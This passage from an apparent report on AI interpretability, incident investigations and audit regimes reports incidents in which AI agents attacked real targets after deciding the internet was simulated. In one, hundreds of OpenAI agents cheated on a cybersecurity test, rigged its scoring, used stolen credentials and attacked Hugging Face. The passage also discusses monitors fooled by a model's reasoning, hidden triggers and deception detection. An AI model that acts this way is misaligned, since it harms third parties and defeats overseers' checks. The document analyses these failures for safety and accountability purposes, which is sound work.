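These results fit the idea that the model had doubts it didn't express, but there is another possible explanation. The part of the autoencoder that writes explanations started as a copy of the model, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 readily recognized the evidence as real. This part could have made the same judgement itself while describing an activation that only recorded the text the model had read. It has less information than a fresh copy because it sees only one activation at a time, but the 19% would be more convincing if compared with the rate for an exercise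 where the internet really was simulated.

The autoencoder also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for this too: the phrases may just describe the text, since the model was likely to carry on after writing its argument that the internet was simulated. Anthropic calls the internal evidence only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own.

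In the second incident, by contrast, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it recognized a real company. The researchers found no internal evidence that the model knew the internet was real while calling it simulated. But they found possible rationalization in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on.

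They found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model stopped after accepting that the target was real. This comparison is useful only if there were enough such answers. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 answers would have about a 48% chance of showing no sign of it.

In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 openly described its target as a real company but assumed that it had permission. The researchers reran the incident from the point where the model found the target. With the prompt unchanged, it went on to interact with the company's site 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The researchers could therefore show, by changing the prompt and without examining the model's internals, that its behavior depended mainly on whether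 it thought it was allowed to proceed.

Anthropic has only a preliminary account of the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Its assessment also leaves out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the institute deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic said in September that it planned to assess the transcripts from that incident as well. It has given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate the other four incidents.

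### OpenAI's incident and the missing model

METR had already investigated a larger incident at OpenAI, with help from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept it. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that their motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

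Investigators at OpenAI, like those at Anthropic, wanted to know why the models had acted as they did, but they had much less to work with. Three people spent a total of six days there, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved after the incident, so they couldn't query it, rerun key moments with altered evidence (as Anthropic did), or record new activations from it. A commenter on the report put that model's share of the activity at 95%.

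They relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to read the transcripts, and one version of it had played a minor part in the incident. METR gave an example of the risk in a footnote quoted by another commenter. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the model that analyzed the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no specific evidence that the model had understated the deception on purpose.

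noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Interpretability wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Unless the developer saved activations during the original run, investigators have to recreate them by running the model on the transcript again, and a false transcript would produce the wrong activations.

Before publishing these findings, METR had called for companies to investigate serious incidents more deeply. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to establish the "motives" behind misbehaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. That would be difficult if a company had already restricted access to the model.

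### What behavioural tests could have found

Most of what Anthropic learned about its cybersecurity incidents came from studying the model's behaviour. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognized the evidence as real, and tests with altered transcripts showed that this evidence barely affected what the model did. The activations added a hint that the model had unspoken doubts. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its interpretability results because researchers have more experience with them, even though relying on written reasoning had misled it in July.

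Mythos 5's reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to flag only about 1% of the model's actions, because the monitor classified them as having no real stakes. When the researchers removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. This change did more to expose the problem than either of the tools that read the model's activations.

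Behavioural tests could also have explained some of the simpler cases. When Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, deleting the reward formula from the prompt was enough to show that the formula was responsible, because the model then always chose odd ones. Anyone who suspected the faulty translations could have found them by searching the training data. But the researchers first needed the idea, which they got from reading the model's activations.

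When a model suspects a test but doesn't say so, its suspicion is harder to study from the outside. An auditor could stop the model and ask whether it thinks it is being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons this might not work as well. Asking could lead the model to look back over the whole transcript and notice clues it had missed, so its answer may not reflect what it suspected at the time. The auditor also can't assume that a model that might be deceptive will answer honestly.

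The Sonnet 4.5 experiment would have been the hardest to replace. A tester could make a scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaved worse, but rewriting the scenario might also change how tempting or harmful the action seemed. Steering changed only the activations and left the scenario's wording the same, though it may have affected more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

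## Whether interpretability can show that a system is safe

When Anthropic's researchers suspected that bad translations in the training data were making a model answer in the wrong language, they only had to find some. Showing that a model has no dangerous fault is much harder, because when a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

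### How sure a developer would have to be

Critch asked how anyone could know that an AI operation is safe to perform a million times if it was safe the first thousand times, in a controlled setting that then changes. Suppose each operation is safe with probability p, and failures are independent. The chance that all million are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times. For this to reach even 55%,

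p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

The developer must therefore be about 99.99994% sure of each operation, which allows roughly six failures in ten million.

A thousand trials without a failure are far too few to show that an operation fails no more than six times in ten million. An operation that fails three times in a thousand has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million. Testers would need about five million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above six in ten million with 95% confidence.

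The calculation assumes that each operation's safety is independent of the others, but one model's operations may all be safe for the same reason. If they are either all safe or all unsafe, a developer who is 55% sure that one is safe should be 55% sure that all million are. This is a good argument for looking inside a model, because one finding about why it behaves safely could cover a huge number of cases. The developer would still have to show that the same reason holds in all of them, including in untested settings.

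The other calculation concerns monitoring. Suppose a company runs a detector on a million conversations, ten of which are dangerous. The detector flags 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, the results are:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | about 990,000 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. This detector is much better than the probe used to detect false claims by AI agents, which missed most dishonest runs at a similar false-alarm rate.

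The company could pass the flagged conversations to another detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, about 9.8 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones remain. A third detector would leave 9.7 dangerous conversations and one harmless one, few enough for a person to read. But if all three share a mistake, such as mistaking fiction for lying, the later detectors will flag the same harmless stories and hardly shorten the list.

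### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 spots and accept a 5% chance of error on each, about 500 will look significant by luck.

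*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as some saliency maps had earlier. In the paper's own example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. They then trained a probe on its activations to tell whether each sentence was positive. The probe did better than guessing, although the network had not been trained.

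The probe could do this because random layers scramble a text but preserve information about it. A review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful". The probe detected this information, but its presence was not evidence that the network had learned to compute anything.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network and calculate

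p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means a network that had learned nothing would rarely give such a good result.

On the trained version of BERT, probes for positive reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but this test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only at the middle layers.

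The researchers also repeated an experiment that had found signs of a world map inside a small language model. The vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer runs already explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end. The model had learned some geography, but its layers contributed much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

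These checks can take little compute, because researchers can often shuffle the labels or randomize part of a network without retraining anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also supports using them. It reports that common overall scores for sparse autoencoders often can't show whether the features reflect anything learned, even though some features clearly do.

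### When two explanations are equally faithful

An explanation can pass the test against random networks and still be incomplete. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) uses "explanatory faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation fits a model. The usual way to test this for a circuit is to freeze everything outside it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example where testing for faithfulness isn't enough to identify a single circuit. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we freeze B at 0, A alone still produces the right output every time. The same is true of B if we freeze A at 0. Each unit is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit by this test, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't decide between them because they are the same size.

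In another experiment, we set the input to 0 and force A to 1. The full network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B outputs 0, so B can't be the whole explanation. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units matches the full network in both cases.

Suppose the input is a sign that nobody is watching, and an output of 1 makes the model misbehave. An auditor who finds A, confirms that it is a faithful circuit and switches it off might think the problem is solved, but B would still produce the misbehaviour. Real networks often contain backup routes like this, as the studies of self-repair found. We know which extra experiment to run in the toy network, but finding the right experiments for a large one is an open problem.

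The test against random networks protects researchers from false positives, but it doesn't reveal what a method has missed. Those omissions matter more to a developer who wants to know that a model is safe.

### Why Nanda gave up on high reliability

Many researchers hoped that interpretability could show that a system is safe. They reasoned that a deceptive AI could say whatever people wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda once believed this, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he argued that people who reason this way hold behavioural tests to a strict standard while assuming that interpretability has no equally deep flaws. He wrote the post partly in reply to Amodei's essay, but later acknowledged that Amodei hadn't explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

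Nanda gives several reasons to doubt that interpretability can show a system is safe. The tools make errors, and researchers have no correct answers to check their results against. Proving that a model contains no deception is also very hard, because it is unclear whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. More generally, he finds it implausible that people could be very confident about any complicated property of a complicated system across unpredictable situations. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural tests to reach this for superintelligent systems.

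One commenter on the post mentioned that Apollo Research had detected strategic deception with linear probes at 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Later experiments by Natarajan and colleagues support his caution, since their deception probe did worse than guessing on one kind of lie.

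Another commenter proposed that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from only that part and run it instead, leaving out anything dangerous hidden in the rest. One reply was that no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Another was that people might not fully understand even the part they had explained. For instance, the exact strengths of an autoencoder's features could carry information that isn't in their labels.

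The proposal is still useful because researchers would only need to show that the rebuilt system works without the unexplained part, instead of showing that this part is harmless. Present methods are far from achieving this. GPT-4's predictions were much worse with an autoencoder's copy in place.

Nanda was not very confident in his forecast. He didn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover, and he thought such systems could well arrive before superintelligence. In a later interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that he didn't think anything else could either.

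### Hendrycks's case against the mechanistic approach

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it is a mistake to try to reverse-engineer networks from their smallest parts. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) compares this to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere. Scientists usually study such systems through larger patterns.

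They also argue that a short explanation of a large model must leave a lot out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what they do, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. A summary can describe the general pattern, but much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these cases are often the dangerous ones.

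Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the field's returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent". In one example, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In another, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task, but those parts explained it less well when the team slightly changed the task's format.

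That judgement was harsh in May 2025, and it is harder to defend now that OpenAI has used a circuit to predict a mistake nobody had looked for and Anthropic has traced a fault in a commercial model to its training data. The argument about length is better, but it applies mainly to claims that a model is safe, because someone explaining a single incident can ignore nearly all of the model.

Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. He and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to jailbreak. Probes and steering take a similar approach, and have the advantage that researchers can test them on a practical task straight away. But researchers have to know which pattern to look for, so unfamiliar kinds of deception are still hard to detect.

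### How little people understand

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton gave the most pessimistic estimate in his October 2026 reply to Cammarata, saying that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata's figure of about 90% could also be roughly right, because it measures the share of neuron poles with one main function rather than how much of a model researchers understand.

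A label for a neuron describes when the neuron is active, but it doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Similarly, someone might know what 90% of the words in a legal contract mean and still not know what the contract requires.

There is no agreed way to measure what fraction of a network people understand, so 0.01% is better read as "almost nothing" than as a measurement. Even limited understanding can be enough to find a specific problem. A doctor can diagnose a broken leg without understanding most of human biology, and an auditor can find a hidden objective in a model without understanding most of the model. But if a claim of safety depends on understanding the whole model, even an estimate a thousand times higher would mean that 90% of it is unexplained.

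### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing can still justify some confidence if people know how often similar audits find problems that exist. Researchers can measure this by planting problems in models, as in the experiment with the hidden objective, and counting how many the auditors find.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. An audit finds such aims with probability s and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is

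0.1 × (1 − s) / [0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9]

| Share of hidden aims the audit finds | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 59% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first rate is the best that agents achieved with natural language autoencoders on the planted objective, without the training data. The second is the best they achieved with an introspection adapter on AuditBench. The table leaves out false alarms, which makes the adapter look better than it is. A clean audit hardly changes the developer's opinion at a rate of 15%, but it would be a substantial reason for confidence at 90%.

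Researchers need to test an audit on many models with planted problems to show that it has a high detection rate. AuditBench has 56 models, and an audit that found the problem in all of them could still miss about 5% of such problems. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 99% of problems, researchers would need about 300 independent cases without a miss. They would need about 3,000 to show the 99.9% that Nanda had in mind.

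The planted problems also have to resemble real ones. Researchers usually plant them by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave strong traces in its activations even when it reads unrelated text. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such traces. The introspection adapter also did worse on behaviours that were there from the start. The detection rate measured on planted problems is therefore probably higher than the rate for natural ones, which may fall further if a developer trains a model against the monitor.

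### Combining evidence with independent errors

Nanda recommends combining several imperfect defences, where interpretability is useful because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If the errors are independent, both miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through.

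Developers should therefore consider how much the methods' errors overlap, as well as how accurate each method is. A weak internal check that catches models missed by behavioural tests could be more useful than an accurate one that catches only models the tests already catch. Researchers could also measure this overlap in planted-problem experiments by running both methods on the same models and reporting which models each method missed.

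Interpretability and behavioral tests probably miss some of the same failures. Activations depend on the input, so if a model misbehaves only in response to a phrase that no test contains, both its answers and its activations may look normal. The lava-grid program is an easier case because it measured the guardrails on every test layout.

Nanda also suggests ways to make behavioural tests less predictable. Testers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested. They could also question many copies of the model that can't coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies. For early systems, he would probably start by monitoring written reasoning rather than with interpretability. One commenter doubted that this would work on the models that matter most, because they might reason in internal states that people can't read. If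 they did, methods that examine those states would become much more important.

More checks make deception riskier for an AI system, even if the checks aren't highly reliable, because any of them might expose it. Nanda thinks this could help a great deal with early powerful systems, which should be easier to monitor than superintelligent ones. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that developers who get the early stages right can be "pretty confident" that such a system isn't sabotaging them.

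### Work towards guarantees

Some researchers want a formal guarantee, which would be stronger evidence than a collection of checks can provide. It would be a mathematical proof that a model never does some specified thing for any input in a given range. Such a proof is hard to produce, but understanding how the network works could help.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

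a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = a + b

Suppose an output y above 1.5 is dangerous. A simple proof method works out the range of each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y can't exceed 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out an output above 1.5.

Someone who studies the network will notice that a and b are never positive together. The network calculates the difference between the two inputs, so y can't exceed 1 and the network is safe. The simple method failed because it ignored a relationship between the units. A large model has vast numbers of such relationships, and a proof that ignores them soon rules out almost no outputs. Researchers would also have to define the danger precisely, which is easy for "an output above 1.5" and very hard for "deceives the user".

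A heuristic guarantee is a reasoned estimate of how likely a failure is, based on the known structure of a network and open to correction. Suppose a dangerous action requires two internal conditions, and each occurs on one input in 10,000. If nothing suggests a connection, we can provisionally treat the conditions as independent and estimate that the action occurs once in 100 million inputs. Testers who sampled a million inputs would probably never see it. If we then discover that the same trigger causes both conditions, the estimate rises to one in 10,000.

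Such estimates could in principle establish the tiny failure rates required by Critch's calculation without millions of trials. But they can be wrong by a huge factor if the model contains an undiscovered connection, as a model with a secret trigger would.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues this ambitious aim. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour and use them to detect and correct misalignment. He calls it "an ambitious bet" and is excited about its chances. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives two reasons to attempt something like it. Understanding a mechanism can distinguish between explanations that look the same from outside, for example by showing whether a model is scheming, much as a debugger directly shows a programmer what many printed messages would only hint at. This knowledge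 may also still apply when future systems look very different from current ones.

ARC is a long way from a guarantee for a frontier model. The 0.01% estimate from Hilton, its vice-president of research, is for the same models that ARC's explanations would eventually have to cover.

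## Accountability and trust between institutions

A developer satisfied with its own model still has to convince others, some of whom have good reasons to doubt its word. Regulators want to know whether a company has kept its promises, and a rival company or country wants to know whether it can safely slow down or disarm. Critch's hope that interpretability could help rivals cooperate rests on game theory, which shows when transparency changes what players choose.

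### When a planned betrayal might be noticed

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) studies several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players chooses whether to cooperate, which costs c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Each player gains b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. But whatever the other player does, a player saves c by defecting, so standard theory predicts that both will defect.

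Standard theory assumes that a player can switch to defecting without affecting what the other does. Capraro and Halpern drop this assumption. Their player intends to cooperate and expects the other to cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she decided to defect instead, the other player would detect this with probability α and defect too. Her expected payoffs are:

cooperate: βb − c

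defect: (1 − α)βb

If she cooperates, she always pays c and receives b with probability β. If she defects, she pays nothing, but receives b only if the other player was going to cooperate and didn't notice her change of plan. Cooperating is at least as good when βb − c ≥ βb − αβb, which simplifies to

αβb ≥ c

Suppose b is 10, c is 2 and β is 0.5. Cooperating is then worth 3 on average, and defecting is worth 5(1 − α). The two are equal when α is 0.4, so she should cooperate if she thinks a planned defection has at least a 40% chance of being noticed. An interpretability-based detector that is far too unreliable to show that a system is safe could therefore still discourage cheating.

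However, if β falls to 0.2, α must be 1, and if β is any lower, no amount of transparency makes cooperation worthwhile. Transparency makes existing trust more useful but can't replace it. A later version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2016), notes that every ordinary Nash equilibrium (an outcome where no player gains by changing only their own choice) is still an equilibrium when players are translucent. Mutual defection is one of these, so two rivals who each expect the other to defect can keep defecting even if they can see each other perfectly.

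The model also has no false alarms. Suppose the other player wrongly detects a defection with probability φ when she is in fact cooperating. Her payoff from cooperating falls to (1 − φ)βb − c, and the condition becomes

(α − φ)βb ≥ c

With the same numbers, the detection rate now has to exceed the false-alarm rate by 40 percentage points. At one setting, the probe for false claims by AI agents caught 57% of dishonest runs but would have flagged about 28% of honest ones, and that 29-point gap would not be enough here.

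Capraro and Halpern developed their model to explain why people cooperate with strangers in anonymous experiments, where nobody can see what they are planning, not to analyze treaties. They suggest that people expect their intentions to show in the laboratory because their faces and habits reveal them in everyday life. The model correctly predicts that people cooperate more when b is larger and less when c is larger. But α and β are only the player's beliefs, and the results don't depend on whether those beliefs are true.

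The paper therefore modestly supports Critch's claim. It shows how transparency could make cooperation rational, but offers no evidence that institutions that inspect each other cooperate more. A defence ministry would probably also want better evidence about α than a person playing for a few dollars would. The other player also has to detect the change of plan in time to respond, but a country might not discover a rival's secret AI system until the rival has used it.

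### Programs that read each other's code

Critch also cited his own theorem about players that are computer programs and can read each other's code before choosing. Earlier researchers had shown that such programs can cooperate if each checks that the other is identical to itself, but a trivial difference in the code would end the cooperation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that programs can cooperate without being identical if they can prove things about each other.

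Take a program that searches through all proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this:

1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. We can therefore prove that if S is provable, S is true.
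3. Löb's theorem states that whenever we can prove "if S is provable, S is true", we can also prove S.
4. So S has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The original theorem ignores limits on time and memory. Critch proved a version for programs that can search only proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough. These programs are also hard to exploit. When such a program faces one that always defects, it finds no valid proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects too.

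But even complete transparency can lead to a bad result. Suppose each program follows a more generous rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If we let S be "both programs defect", the same four steps show that both will defect. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described surprises of this kind in a 2022 paper. So two governments that design their AI systems to be trusting and open could still end up in conflict, depending on the exact rule each system follows.

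### Why AI developers are harder to read

The programs in Critch's theorem can read all of each other's code, but companies and countries have reasons to refuse such access. A company that gave a rival its model's weights would be giving away its main product. A country would have an even stronger reason to refuse, because anyone with the weights of a military system can use them to find inputs that make it fail. Inspecting an AI system might therefore reveal how to disable it, whereas an inspector can count missiles without learning how to disable them.

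Developers also keep secrets about how they train and use their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions, though a rival would still have to trust the evaluators.

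Even full access wouldn't reproduce the conditions of the theorem, because nobody can prove that a large neural network will cooperate. An inspector would have to rely on tools that make mistakes, and would also have to confirm that the inspected model is the one in use. That confirmation can be difficult even when the developer is willing to be tested. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

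Given these differences, Critch's claim is still plausible for companies that already trust each other somewhat and can agree on an inspector, but it is much weaker for hostile states.

### The case for white-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers will miss too much. With white-box access, an auditor can do three more things:

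- **Search for failures systematically.** Gradients show which small changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, so the auditor doesn't have to guess at jailbreaks.
- **Fine-tune the model.** If a little extra training makes a model explain how to build a weapon, its safety training had only suppressed that knowledge.
- **Study its activations.** The auditor can use probes, steering and the other methods of interpretability to look for causes of behaviour that the answers don't reveal.

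Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor who knows how a developer trained a model can make better guesses about what might have gone wrong. To protect secrets, auditors could work under legal agreements on the developer's premises and keep the weights there. Casper and colleagues also say that auditors should disclose what access they had, because finding no problems means much less if the auditors could only send prompts.

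*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and lets auditors test the actual system instead of a description of it. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for models that can recognize tests. But it is right that white-box access has drawbacks, and it raises the question of when an auditor needs that access. The case for white-box access is strongest when a developer claims that a model has no hidden aims, because behavioural tests alone can't settle that claim.

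Auditors may also need to start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such a test couldn't have caught it. A company can also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The risk depends partly on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

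### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Only Goodfire's task is explicitly to analyze model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the work as monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's independence is also complicated. Anthropic backs the company, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying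 it. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less to help the public hold OpenAI to account.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms for a six-week study of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and documents that make the case for safety. Transluce does a lot of interpretability research, but the terms don't mention activations or weights, so this is mostly black-box access with better records.

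Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if the danger arises before release. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce will also publish what further access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, the kind of disclosure Casper and colleagues wanted.

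Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. If an OpenAI employee tells the team something relevant, the team can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the team can report the refusal.

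Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

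### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto METR's conclusions.

These terms are much better than those METR had a few months earlier. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface for outside software, with access to raw chains of thought, and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had to rely entirely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, although it made no redactions.

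METR has already used its new access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning.

However, readers can't check much of the evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, but those same developers would need convincing before they agreed to slow down together.

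They would therefore have to take METR's word for it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared building also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

Dario Amodei has called embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI development, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that the comparison leaves out the legal authority bank supervisors have, and the objection still holds under the terms Anthropic later published for its evaluators. METR does have one advantage as a go-between, because the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI both now let it work inside their companies.

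### What laws and pledges require

None of the main arrangements clearly requires outsiders to inspect a model's internals:

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Inspection of weights or activations |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | Allowed, and the main purpose |
| Apollo Research and METR at OpenAI | No | Possible, but the stated tasks mostly concern behaviour and training |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Absent from the published terms |
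| METR at Anthropic | No | Possible with employee-like access |
| White House accord | No | Left open |
| Illinois law | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Not guaranteed by the duty to have an audit |
| EU code of practice | No, but signing it helps show compliance with the law | Allowed where appropriate |

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. A company could apparently keep this pledge by having an accountancy firm check its procedures.

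The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. This improves on the voluntary schemes, which let developers choose whether to have an audit. But a right to audit a company does not by itself include a right to examine the internals of its models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to endorsing internal inspection. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should give evaluators of their riskiest models adequate access, which can include access to activations and gradients. Some of these evaluators should generally be independent. The words "where appropriate" leave companies a lot of discretion, but a regulator could make the requirement firmer as the methods improve. Critch expected technical research to support regulation in this way.

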